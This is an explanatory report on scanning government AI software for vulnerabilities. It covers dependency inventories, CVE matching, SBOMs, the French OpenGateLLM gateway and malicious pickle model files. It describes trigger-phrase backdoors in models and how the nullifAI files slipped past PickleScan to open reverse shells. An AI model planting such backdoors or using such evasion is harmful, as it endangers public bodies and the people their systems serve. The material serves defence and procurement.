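# Vulnerability scanning of government AI software: models, libraries and dependencies

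## What a government AI system is made of and what a scan checks

Vulnerability scanning is the automated search of software for security weaknesses. Public bodies have long scanned their servers and websites, and they now have to scan their AI systems too. This is harder because a public body usually writes only a small share of the AI system it runs. One company trained the model, a university group started the software that serves it, hundreds of separate open-source projects maintain the libraries that software depends on, and a cloud provider may own the machines. These parts, together with the tools used to build them, form the AI software stack. An attack that reaches its target through a part or tool supplied by someone else is a supply-chain attack.

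Governments are adding such systems quickly. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, five times the number for 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The 2025 count leaves out the Defense Department. Knowledge of what the systems contain has not kept up. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, draws on a workshop with people from government and industry. In the small survey behind the workshop, which covered 18 people from 13 organisations, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain.

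### From the request down

When a caseworker in a benefits agency pastes a claimant's letter into a web page and asks for a summary, the page is part of the application, the layer that staff see. The application checks who the caseworker is, adds standing instructions to the request, may fetch the relevant regulations from a database, and displays the answer. The agency's developers or a contractor usually write it, and it is often the only part of the stack written specifically for the agency.

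The application passes the request to a gateway, a program that holds the access keys for several models, counts usage and forwards each request to the right model. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, is a common choice. A gateway lets an agency change models without rewriting its applications, but it also puts the keys and much of the traffic in one place.

If the agency buys a hosted service, the gateway sends the request to a supplier such as OpenAI or Microsoft. Everything beyond that point belongs to the supplier, and the agency's scanners can't reach it. If the agency runs its own model, the request goes to serving software, which loads the model into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), queues requests and returns text. vLLM, an open-source project that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started, is widely used for this. The model consists of its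 weights, the numbers set during training, in files that can run to hundreds of gigabytes. Developers such as Mistral and Alibaba publish weights for anyone to use, and agencies or their contractors download them from public sites such as Hugging Face, sometimes in a version that a third party has compressed or trained further.

Serving software needs Python libraries to run, such as PyTorch for the arithmetic. Most of these come from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A library that another program needs to run is called a dependency. Libraries have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, so a team that chooses ten libraries may well install two hundred, most of them written by people the team has never heard of. The Python code runs on top of native GPU libraries, which are compiled programs that drive the graphics processors. Nvidia supplies most of these libraries.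 Many of Nvidia's come without source code, so a buyer can examine only the compiled file.

Engineers pack all this into a container image, the file from which a computer starts a container. A container is a sealed package that holds a program with the libraries and the parts of the operating system it needs. The image for the summary service might hold a trimmed version of Linux, Python, PyTorch, Nvidia's libraries and vLLM, and it will start the same way on a developer's laptop as in the agency's data centre. Teams usually start from a base image that a software vendor or an open-source project publishes, and any flaws in that base remain in their image until somebody rebuilds it.

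The build pipeline is the automated system that tests the code, assembles the image and publishes it, usually on a service such as GitHub or GitLab. It holds the credentials for releasing software in the agency's name. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre place pipelines among the "grey zones" of the AI supply chain, where nobody is clearly in control, because they commonly pull scripts and packages from public registries, updates often start automatically, and different teams or vendors may maintain different stages.

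Official lists of AI components are broader than this. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other national agencies, names five groups: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The scanners that most organisations own cover software well, models partly, and data and chips hardly at all.

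### Accidents, inserted code and trained-in behaviour

A part of the stack can do harm in three different ways, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

The most common vulnerability is an accidental flaw in legitimate code. For example, many AI applications store accounts and conversations in a database called PostgreSQL. In 2026 its developers fixed a module that confused one type of data with another, a mistake that an attacker could use to run programs on the database server. The remedy was to install the corrected version.

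Malicious code differs from accidental flaws because someone put it there on purpose. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a package to PyPI named torchtriton, the name of a genuine PyTorch component. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre report that it stole data about the computers of people who installed it. The newest version of a component is generally the safest against accidental flaws, but torchtriton's victims were harmed by installing something new.

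A model can also produce harmful results when its files contain no harmful code. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort grant applications, and someone has trained it to approve any application that contains a certain phrase. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The behaviour is spread across billions of ordinary-looking numbers in the model. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the original training data or later, when a supplier trains the model further on specialist material. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre warn that a model may already have passed its safety checks before this later training.

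The risk in a model file can come from inserted code or from how the model behaves. Some model files carry ordinary malicious code, because pickle, an older file format for weights, allows a file to run instructions as it loads. A scanner can look for that code. The joint guidance treats the two risks separately. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, it recommends safer file formats and integrity checks, which address tampered files, and initial and periodic performance tests, which address the model's behavior.

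### CVE identifiers, severity scores, hashes and pinning

Most ordinary scanning relies on a shared catalogue of known flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public name for one flaw in one product, which vendors, scanners and newspapers can all use to refer to the same thing. The MITRE corporation maintains the programme, which dates from 1999, with US government sponsorship. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), authorised vendors and researchers in many countries also assign identifiers. The PostgreSQL mistake, for example, is CVE-2026-14671. Determinate Systems' *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard* lists it as affecting versions before 18.5, 17.11, 16.15, 15.19 and 14.24. A scanner therefore needs only the product's name and version number to determine that a server on version 16.14 has the flaw and one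 on 16.15 does not.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Analysts calculate the score by assessing whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether a login is necessary, and how much the attacker could then read, alter or shut down. A flaw that scores 9.0 or higher is critical. In November 2026, Sazabi's *A free CVE feed for agents* listed a 9.1 for a flaw that allowed forged replies in Net::DNS, a library for looking up internet addresses, and a 6.9 (medium) for one that could exhaust the resources of wgcloud, a monitoring tool. Suppliers often tie their repair deadlines to these severity bands. Determinate Systems, for example, allows itself seven days to fix a critical flaw and 90 days to fix a low one.

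The score doesn't account for how an agency uses the affected system, though. A 9.1 on a machine that no outsider can reach may matter less than a 6.9 on a public website. This was a smaller problem when there were fewer flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites one tracker's count of 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by mid-November, against 48,150 in all of 2025, while the security company VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, responded in June 2026 with a directive that requires federal agencies to set repair deadlines by risk. Agencies must consider whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue (CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited), whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. In the worst combination,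 agencies have three days to repair the flaw and must run a forensic check for an earlier break-in.

CVE records are also less complete than they used to be. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to the records. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and on 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add these details to every record (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises flaws listed in the KEV catalogue and flaws in software that federal agencies use or in a defined class of critical software (SecurityWeek, 2026). The rest appear in the database with no date for further work. A scanner that relies on NIST's product lists will miss a flaw that lacks one, which seems likely to happen with an obscure Python library three layers down in an AI system. Scanners that also use other public lists, such as GitHub's advisories, are less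 affected.

Malicious packages and tampered models require other tools because there may be no CVE to match. One such tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one digit in a hundred-gigabyte weights file produces an entirely different result. An agency that tested a model in March can record its hash and compare it with the file's hash in June. A match proves that the file is the same one, though it may already have been unsafe in March.

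Pinning applies the same idea to dependencies. If a project's dependency list allows "version 2.0 or later" of a library, the first build after version 2.7 is released will install it, no matter who released it. If the list specifies exactly 2.6.1, the version stays the same until someone edits the list. If the list includes the file's hash, the installer will also reject a different file with the same version number. However, a team that never updates its pinned versions keeps every accidental flaw that researchers have since found in them, even though it is protected from new malicious releases.

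### Six kinds of scan

Commercial products often bundle several checks under one name, which hides how different the checks are.

| Scan | Question | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version matching | Does any component have a published flaw? | Flaws nobody has reported; components missing from the list |
| Static analysis | Does the code contain a dangerous pattern? | Faults that appear only in operation |
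| Malware scanning | Does a file resemble known malicious code, or act like it? | New or well-disguised code |
| Model-file scanning | Could loading this file run code? | Backdoors in the weights |
| Secret scanning | Has someone left a password or key in the files? | Keys in an unfamiliar form |
| Testing a running system | What can an attacker do to the live service? | Anything the tester cannot reach |

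Most routine scanning is version matching. The scanner opens each layer of a container image, reads the records left by package installers, and compares each component's name and version with lists of known flaws. The results can be no better than the scanner's inventory of components, which is why governments increasingly ask for an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of components. Scanners can miss native GPU libraries, because a developer may copy a compiled file into an image without leaving an installation record.

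Static analysis examines code without running it. A typical rule traces text from a web request through the program and raises an alarm if the text can end up inside a system command. The method can find flaws that have no CVE yet, including those in the agency's own application, but it produces many false alarms that somebody has to read. Malware scanners compare files with samples of known attacks, and some run a new package in a closed test environment to check, for instance, whether it collects passwords during installation. Model-file scanners inspect a file of weights for executable instructions without loading the file.

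Secret scanning checks for carelessness by the agency more than by its suppliers. Access keys tend to have recognisable formats, so a program can find them in source code, image layers and a project's saved history, where a key remains after a developer has deleted it from the current version. In an AI service, the gateway's keys are the obvious target for attackers.

The British Government Digital Service's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service* scans the running, internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for some 1,000 types of weakness. Under the UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy*, every government organisation must allow these scans. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reports that the service cut the median repair time from 50 days to 8 for faults in internet domain settings, and from 53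 days to 32 for other flaws. The second, much smaller improvement is the more relevant one for AI software. A scan from the internet also cannot detect a model server on an internal network.

None of the six reliably detects a backdoor. A tester who queries the running model will find one only by happening to enter the trigger.

### What is different in a public body

Public bodies buy more of their AI than they build. Brookings found that, among fully deployed US federal uses in 2025 with a recorded origin, contractors were involved in 72% and agencies developed the other 28% entirely in-house. Most entries in the inventory give no origin, so the true share could differ a good deal. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, which summarised an earlier inventory, put in-house development at about half. That figure covered all reported uses, including pilots and plans, and agencies seem to build many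 trials themselves and then turn to contractors for the finished service. An agency that buys a finished service may receive neither source code nor model weights, so what it can check depends on the contract. Agencies are not learning much from each other's contracts. Officials at four agencies, including Defense and Homeland Security, told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that their policies did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons about testing requirements.

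The records are also sensitive, which limits how the systems can be scanned. Brookings counted 166 health and medical uses of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 170 law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. A tool that uploads suspicious files to its maker's cloud may be acceptable in a shop but unlawful in a hospital, and a tester cannot freely attack a live system that holds case files.

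Smaller agencies often rely on shared platforms such as USAi, a common AI service for the US federal government. One competent team can then scan on behalf of many agencies, including some that could not afford to do their own scanning. But a flaw the team misses in the shared gateway exposes every agency that uses it.

US federal systems change slowly because each needs an authorisation to operate, which officials grant after a security assessment at a single point in time. A major change typically triggers another assessment, which makes a three-day repair deadline hard to meet. Attackers, meanwhile, are getting faster. The median time from publication of a CVE to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to the VulnCheck figures that Cornelißen reports. Delay can also protect an agency, since one that installs new releases weeks late will often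 avoid a malicious release that its publisher withdrew within hours.

Some defence and intelligence systems run on networks with no internet connection. This keeps many attackers out, but a scanner on such a network must use a copy of the vulnerability lists that someone brings in by hand or through a controlled transfer. At the 2026 rate of publication, a month-old copy lacks roughly nine thousand CVEs.

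## Listing the components: the French government's OpenGateLLM

OpenGateLLM is an open-source gateway developed by Etalab, part of DINUM, the French government's central digital directorate. It is the gateway behind Albert API, a service DINUM runs to give government departments access to language models. Civil servants can request access and receive credentials by email within 24 hours. Their software can then send text, recordings or scanned documents to a model, so their department doesn't need to run its own graphics processors.

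According to code.gouv.fr, the state's catalogue of its public source code, OpenGateLLM used to be called albert-api, which is nearly the same name as the service. Scanners match on names, so an old inventory that lists albert-api will not match an advisory about OpenGateLLM.

OpenGateLLM's code and documentation are public, so it is a good example of how an inventory works. These files show what the software can use but not which versions DINUM has installed, so nothing below is evidence of a flaw in the live service.

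### The parts of the service

As of November 2025, OpenGateLLM's *Configuration* listed two databases that the gateway requires: PostgreSQL, where it can log usage, and Redis, which keeps data in memory for speed. OpenGateLLM's *Models* adds that the gateway needs an embedding model. This kind of model turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which lets a program search documents by subject as well as by exact words. Most other parts are optional.

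| Job | Software named in the documentation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Main database | PostgreSQL | Required |
| Fast temporary storage | Redis | Required |
| Embeddings | Hugging Face Text Embeddings Inference | An embedding model is required; this server is recommended |
| Text generation | vLLM | Optional; recommended server |
| Sorting search results by relevance | Hugging Face Text Embeddings Inference | Optional; recommended server |
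| Speech to text | A server for OpenAI's Whisper model | Optional; recommended server |
| Document search | Elasticsearch or Qdrant | Optional |
| Reading PDF files | Marker, or Albert API itself | Optional |
| Web search | Brave or DuckDuckGo | Optional |
| Queue for slow tasks | Celery | Optional |
| Error reports | Sentry | Optional |
| Staff login | ProConnect, the French state's sign-in service | Optional |

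Some of these are programs that an operator installs, and a scanner can read their version numbers. Others, such as Brave's web search, are hosted services that their providers change without notice, and customers have no version number to check. The gateway can also forward requests to models hosted by OpenAI or Mistral.

Documentation is a poor source of version numbers for an inventory. OpenGateLLM's *Vector Store* has sample settings that install Elasticsearch 9.0.2 and Qdrant 1.11.5, but these are examples for people setting up the software, and an operator may well run newer versions.

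Documentation also goes out of date. In August 2026 the live service's technical description, DINUM's *Albert API*, linked to the documentation and licence of a different program, OpenGateRAG, which code.gouv.fr lists as a separate project by the same team. The functions for storing and searching documents have probably moved there. If so, an inventory of OpenGateLLM alone would leave out part of the service.

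The models change even faster. Albert API's *Modèles disponibles* listed 13 in October 2026, from seven developers: Mistral, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, LightOn, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Three were available on a trial basis. According to the same page, a Qwen coding model was due to be removed on 31 October and Mistral Small 3.2 on 1 December, with models from DeepSeek and Google to replace them.

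Users who request a model by an alias don't have to rewrite their software each time the model changes. In October the alias "openweight-code" pointed to the Qwen model, and DINUM was considering the DeepSeek model as its successor. But aliases make it harder to keep an accurate inventory. For example, the service still accepts the name mistral-medium-2508 but answers with the newer Mistral Medium 3.5, so a department that lists its models from its own settings would record the wrong one. A similar problem may have arisen in the DeepSeek trial, which began on 26 July, yet the page links to a release labelled 0731. If that label is a date, the model files changed during the trial while the service's name for the model, deepseek-v4-flash, stayed the same.

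### From a dependency file to an inventory

An inventory of Python software usually starts with the file in which developers declare the libraries they use. At least in early 2025, OpenGateLLM's declared libraries included version 1.43.0 of openai, which lets a program send requests to any model server that follows OpenAI's conventions.

The installer then works out what that library needs. The openai library uses httpx to make web requests, httpx uses httpcore to manage connections, and httpcore uses h11 to read and write messages. A developer who asked only for openai therefore also gets h11, three steps down. Working out this tree of packages is called resolving the dependencies. The result can change from one day to the next, because the installer normally picks the newest version of each package that is compatible with the others.

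Many teams save the resolved dependencies in a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and often its hash. A scanner can read the whole dependency tree from this file. Without one, the scanner has to resolve the dependencies again and may get different versions from those the developers installed.

A Python lock file doesn't cover the operating system, so the inventory also needs to include the container image. OpenGateLLM's build files start from an image labelled "python 3.12-slim", which contains Python and a reduced version of Debian Linux. A scanner reads Debian's list of installed packages, then looks for the records that Python's installer leaves beside each library. The label is not precise enough for an inventory, because the publishers of the base image reuse it for each new build. An image's digest, which is a hash, identifies a single build.

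Comparing the two lists shows which packages are in the image but not in the lock file. Such a package may have come from a line somebody added by hand to the build instructions, and the team's routine updates won't cover it.

code.gouv.fr's *GitHub / etalab-ia / OpenGateLLM* shows how far an automatic inventory can fall short. The page has 14 dependency entries. Eleven are scripts that the build pipeline borrows from other projects on GitHub, two are the Python base image, which appears twice, and just one, openai 1.43.0, is a Python package. OpenGateLLM plainly uses others: its configuration guide tells operators how to pass settings to the Python libraries for Redis, Elasticsearch, Qdrant and Sentry. One possible reason for the gap is that Python projects can declare dependencies in optional groups, which some tools skip.

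The list was also fifteen months old. In April 2026 the catalogue had recorded changes to OpenGateLLM's code from that same day, but it had last updated the project's dependencies on 24 January 2025. The catalogue is meant to help people find government code, not to serve as a security inventory. But its dependency list looks much like the ones scanners use, and a reader can't tell from the page that most of the packages are missing.

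### Matching one library against an advisory

Each component on the list needs an identifier that a program can look up. The most useful one for open-source libraries is the Package-URL, which combines the place a package comes from with its name and version. For example, the Package-URL for version 0.14.0 of h11 is pkg:pypi/h11@0.14.0. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses an older scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which is built around a vendor and a product. CPE works better for Microsoft's software than for a library maintained by a few volunteers, because someone first has to decide who the library's vendor is.

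The h11 library provides a real match. Suppose a team installed openai 1.43.0 in January 2025 and saved the resulting versions in a lock file. The file would list h11 0.14.0, the newest version at the time. In April 2025, h11's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-43859. The library did not check strictly enough how each piece of a message ended. This could allow request smuggling, an attack that exploits differences in how two servers interpret where one web request ends and the next begins. The flaw affects all versions below 0.16.0.

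The scanner now has three facts to compare:

- the package in the lock file is h11 from PyPI, and so is the package in the advisory
- the installed version is 0.14.0
- the affected versions are those below 0.16.0

The scanner compares the version numbers part by part. The first parts are equal, and 14 is less than 16, so it reports a match. A program that compared the versions as text would place 0.9.0 after 0.16.0, because the character 9 sorts after the character 1, and so would miss the flaw in one of the oldest releases.

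A scan in January would have found nothing, even though the lock file in this example did not change between January and April, so a single scan before launch is not enough. An agency that keeps its inventories can compare them with new advisories every day without opening the software again.

Fixing a transitive dependency can take more than one update. Releases of httpcore from before the disclosure accepted only h11 versions below 0.15, so a team that wanted the corrected h11 also had to update httpcore.

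Some projects deal with this by setting version limits on packages they depend on only indirectly. LiteLLM's dependency file has a group of such limits under a comment about security fixes, covering five packages and citing ten CVEs. For example, it requires h11 0.16.0 or later because of CVE-2025-43859. The comment calls these limits "explicit pins", but most only set a minimum version, which still allows any newer release, including a malicious one.

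### NVD, OSV and the EU database

The quality of a match depends on where the list of affected versions comes from. Many newer NVD records lack NIST's product lists, but a scanner can instead use version ranges from the organisation that assigned the CVE, if it supplied them.

For Python libraries, OSV is usually the better source. Google started this free database, which gathers advisories from GitHub, the Python community and many other open-source projects into one format. OSV records use the same package names as PyPI and list the versions that introduced and fixed each flaw. The scanner can therefore compare them directly with a lock file, without anyone having to guess a vendor's name. OSV also includes reports of malicious packages, most of which never receive a CVE.

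The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the EU's own vulnerability database to the public in 2025. It assigns European identifiers, links them to CVEs and marks flaws that attackers are exploiting. European public bodies can use it as a source that does not depend on US budgets. However, its entries are organised by vendor and product, like the NVD's, so it works better for commercial software than for a library like h11.

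The same flaw can have different identifiers in different databases. The h11 flaw has both a CVE and a GitHub identifier, GHSA-vqfr-h8mv-ghfj, and LiteLLM's file lists only GitHub identifiers for its versions of the image library Pillow and the encryption library cryptography. A scanner must match identifiers that refer to the same flaw, or it will count the flaw twice and may show it as open after it has been repaired.

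### What version matching misses

Much of what the cryptography library does happens in OpenSSL, a separate encryption library written in C. The version on PyPI includes a compiled copy of OpenSSL, but a typical scanner checks only the Python package's name and version. It will therefore miss a flaw in the bundled OpenSSL unless someone publishes a second advisory for the Python package. The maintainers of cryptography publish such advisories, but many smaller projects don't. AI software is particularly exposed to this gap because its heaviest calculations run in compiled code. A Python standard adopted in 2025 lets authors include an SBOM of the bundled parts in the package, which will help only where authors do so.

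Developers also paste code from one project into another by hand, which copies any flaws in it and leaves no installation record. Several model servers have shared a serious flaw for this reason. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) recommends treating copied code as a dependency and listing it as if it were the project's own modified version of the original. The advice is sound, but it depends on developers remembering and disclosing where they got the code.

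Some models on Hugging Face also need Python files, which their developers store next to the weights. If the operator allows it, the loading software can download and run those files when the server starts. By then the scanner has finished checking the container image, and the files have no package name for it to look up.

The weights often arrive the same way. Adding a hundred gigabytes to an image makes it slow to move, so an engineer building one for vLLM may leave the model out and have the server fetch it from shared storage. A complete and correct scan of that image can therefore list no models. The French catalogue's list of 14 dependencies includes none of Albert API's 13 models.

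Version matching also cannot find a flaw that nobody has published. Unpublished flaws include those that maintainers fix in a routine release without an advisory, and nearly all those in code that an agency writes for its own use. Version matching does not detect poor settings either. OpenGateLLM's sample configuration uses "changeme" as a placeholder for the master key, which has every permission. If an operator forgot to replace it, a version scan would not detect the mistake.

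### The SBOM minimum elements of July 2026

An SBOM puts the inventory into a standard format that organisations can share. CISA and 17 international partner agencies published the current minimum elements for an SBOM on 29 July 2026, replacing a US list from 2021. These recommendations create no new legal duty, though some jurisdictions require suppliers to provide an SBOM.

The list has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, the method used to calculate the hash, and its relationship to other components. The remaining nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, with which tool, and when. One of the new fields, the generation context, records whether the author made the list from source code, during the build or from the finished product. A buyer needs to know this because a list made from source code will not show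 what the build instructions added later.

The biggest change is that the new version calls for all components, including transitive dependencies. The 2021 version called only for top-level dependencies because the tools of the time could do little more. Under CISA's practical test, someone who receives an SBOM should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component is not on the list. The French catalogue's list would fail this test, because an operator who searched it for h11 in April 2025 would have found nothing and could have ruled out the flaw too soon.

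SBOM authors also have to distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. A supplier may have a good reason to keep a component secret, but CISA advises that buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it leaves out essential data.

CISA writes that data quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect SBOMs to be accurate, but its document does not cover methods for checking accuracy and completeness. CISA does suggest using tools that analyse compiled files to look for components missing from the list. A digital signature, another of the new fields, proves that nobody has altered an SBOM since its author signed it, though the signed list may itself be wrong or incomplete.

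The elements are limited for AI in two ways. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, so a supplier can follow the recommendations without mentioning the model weights. CISA also regards the treatment of hosted services as unsettled. Their operators change the software so often that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm them and their customers, so CISA suggests that customers might instead request a snapshot automatically when they need one.

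The two dominant file formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX began in OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and SPDX began at the Linux Foundation as a way of recording licences. Both are now international standards, and each has fields for models and datasets. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that other tools can read. For most agencies, whether their scanner can import the file matters more than which format it uses.

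### The G7 list for AI systems

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies and works with the European Commission, published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". The 50 elements, arranged in seven clusters, are voluntary and supplement the ordinary SBOM elements.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when and with what tool |
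| System level properties | 9 | The system's components, the flow of data between them and its intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training methods and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and statistics of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and links to known flaws |
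| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The system cluster covers information that a list of installed packages would not include. One of its elements describes the flow of data, including calls to outside services. If a gateway sent questions to a web search company, this element would have to show it.

This sample fills in the models cluster for gpt-oss-120b to show how much of it an outsider can complete. Albert API offers the model for complex general tasks. The details come from Albert API's list, the model's Hugging Face repository (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*), and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The sample is not DINUM's own record.

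| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | gpt-oss-120b |
| Identifier | openai/gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face |
| Version | Revision b5c939d, the latest in October 2025 |
| Timestamp | 5 August 2025 (release date) |
| Producer | OpenAI |
| Description | Reasoning model for use in agents, with web search and Python |
| Hash value | Unknown |
| Hash algorithm | Unknown |
| Properties | 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time; weights in safetensors format |
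| Input and output | Text only; up to 131,072 tokens (pieces of words) at once |
| Training | See the model card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, with a separate OpenAI usage policy; open weights |
| External references | Model card and Hugging Face repository |

Eleven of the thirteen entries could be filled in from public web pages alone. The other two concern the file's hash and are marked "unknown", as the G7 group tells authors to do when they don't have the file. Without the hash, nobody can later prove that the file on the server is the one OpenAI published. An operator has the file and could easily calculate the hash.

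Even then, the operator would have to decide what to hash. The repository holds 196 gigabytes and has folders named "original" and "metal" besides the main files, so the record should list which files the hash covers. The revision number can't replace the hash because two revisions can contain identical weights. Revision b5c939d, for example, changed only the explanatory text on the front page. Albert API's public page links to the repository but doesn't specify a revision.

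The dataset cluster would be much emptier. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b without the training data, so an operator could not provide a hash of the data or describe its sources in any detail. Most open-weight models have the same problem.

Several of the G7 elements are hard to measure or define. The "security metrics" element covers measures such as robustness but doesn't specify a test, so two suppliers could report figures that buyers can't compare. The dataset cluster suggests recording the mean, variance and skewness where relevant, which makes sense for a table of benefit payments but very little for a collection of web pages. Some clusters also overlap. The system cluster covers all software dependencies and frameworks in the AI system, and the infrastructure cluster covers third-party libraries and frameworks needed to run it, so PyTorch could go in either.

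The agencies considered adding a separate element to record how much an AI system can decide or do on its own. They recognised that this would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out because countries may deal with it in other ways, such as safety rules. For a public body, knowing whether a compromised system can only draft letters or can also approve payments is probably more useful than several of the dataset statistics.

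For vulnerability scanning, the most useful parts of the list are those that identify something exactly: names, versions, hashes and links between components. An agency with limited time could reasonably ask for these first and treat the rest as supporting information. The G7 group states that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient on its own. It has to be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, because the list does not show whether any component is dangerous.

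### VEX statements

Comparing a component list with advisories produces many matches that turn out not to matter. For example, an attack on the h11 flaw works only if another server in front of the library, such as a proxy that receives traffic from the internet, also misreads the message. Fixing either program stops the attack. A scanner that finds h11 0.14.0 reports the flaw in every case because it has no information about the proxy.

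Suppliers can answer this with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice about one flaw in one product. The statement lists the product as affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. A supplier that answers "not affected" should give a reason, for example that its product never uses the faulty part of the library. Suppliers can publish the statement on its own, inside a CycloneDX file, or in an advisory that follows the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF). The agency's scanner then uses the statement to remove the match from the list of urgent work or move it up.

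This can save a lot of work when many departments share a platform, since one team can investigate a flaw and publish the answer for everyone. But the agency has to trust the supplier's judgement, and a supplier with many unrepaired flaws has an obvious reason to decide that some of them don't count. The answer can also go out of date. If a supplier declares its gateway unaffected by the h11 flaw because of the proxy in front of it, that stops being true when someone replaces the proxy.

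## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that attacked the computer of anyone who loaded them. Each file contained a short Python program that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker type commands from a server they control. The victim's computer starts the connection, so a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it. Neither model had a CVE, so a version scan would not have detected them.

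Hugging Face checks uploads with PickleScan, an open-source scanner for pickle files, which had not marked either model as unsafe. One probable reason is that the models used a different compression format from the ZIP archives in which PyTorch normally stores models. This also kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. Neither model imitated a popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of a new method than a live attack.

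The other, more serious reason was that the pickle data was damaged at a point after the malicious code. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. The program that loads pickle files doesn't check the whole file first. It carries out the instructions in order, so it had already run the attacker's code when it reached the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless test file that wrote text to disk. PickleScan flagged the intact version and reported only an error for the damaged one, but both versions wrote the text.

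ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI and reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to find dangerous functions in damaged files. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, researchers at Wiz, Checkmarx and other companies had also found ways to spread malware through pickle files.

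### How loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file holds a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. Most of these instructions are routine, such as "make a list" or "add this item to it". But some import a Python function by name, and others call that function with values from the file.

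Even a harmless model saved in the pickle format needs instructions to import and call functions. Its file may import a PyTorch function that turns raw bytes into a table of numbers, then call it once for each layer of the model. But pickle does not restrict which functions a file can import, so a malicious file can name the function that runs operating system commands, and the interpreter will call it. Researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011, but PyTorch still adopted pickle as its standard model format in 2018.

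The share of Hugging Face repositories that still use pickle depends on which ones are counted. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that only 9.3% relied on pickle. These figures suggest that most new models avoid pickle, but they do not measure a fall from 45% to 9%, because the earlier count includes old models that people still download. An agency that uses an older model for translation or image recognition is more likely to encounter pickle than one that installs a recent chatbot.

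A well-known publisher is no guarantee of a safer format. The 929 repositories in the 9.3% include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

Model scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them. PickleScan and ModelScan, an open-source tool from the company Protect AI, extract the names of the functions the file would import and compare them with a list. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, also translates the instructions into Python code that an analyst can read.

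ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions and flags any it finds. Fickling uses a list of permitted functions and flags anything else. PickleScan uses both kinds of list. It labels a function on neither list suspicious and leaves the decision to the user.

Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues for listing permitted functions rather than forbidden ones. A complete list of forbidden functions would have to cover virtually every Python library, because a harmless-looking function in an obscure library may call a dangerous one. Permitted functions are easier to list because popular models mostly import the same few. Fickling's list for AI files includes only functions that cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, import anything else, or load another pickle file.

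JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) defends forbidden lists, arguing that a permitted list that is too strict delays projects and leads developers to switch the check off. JFrog, which sells its own scanner, argues that a forbidden list works well if a research team keeps it up to date. Users are still exposed between the discovery of a new trick and the update.

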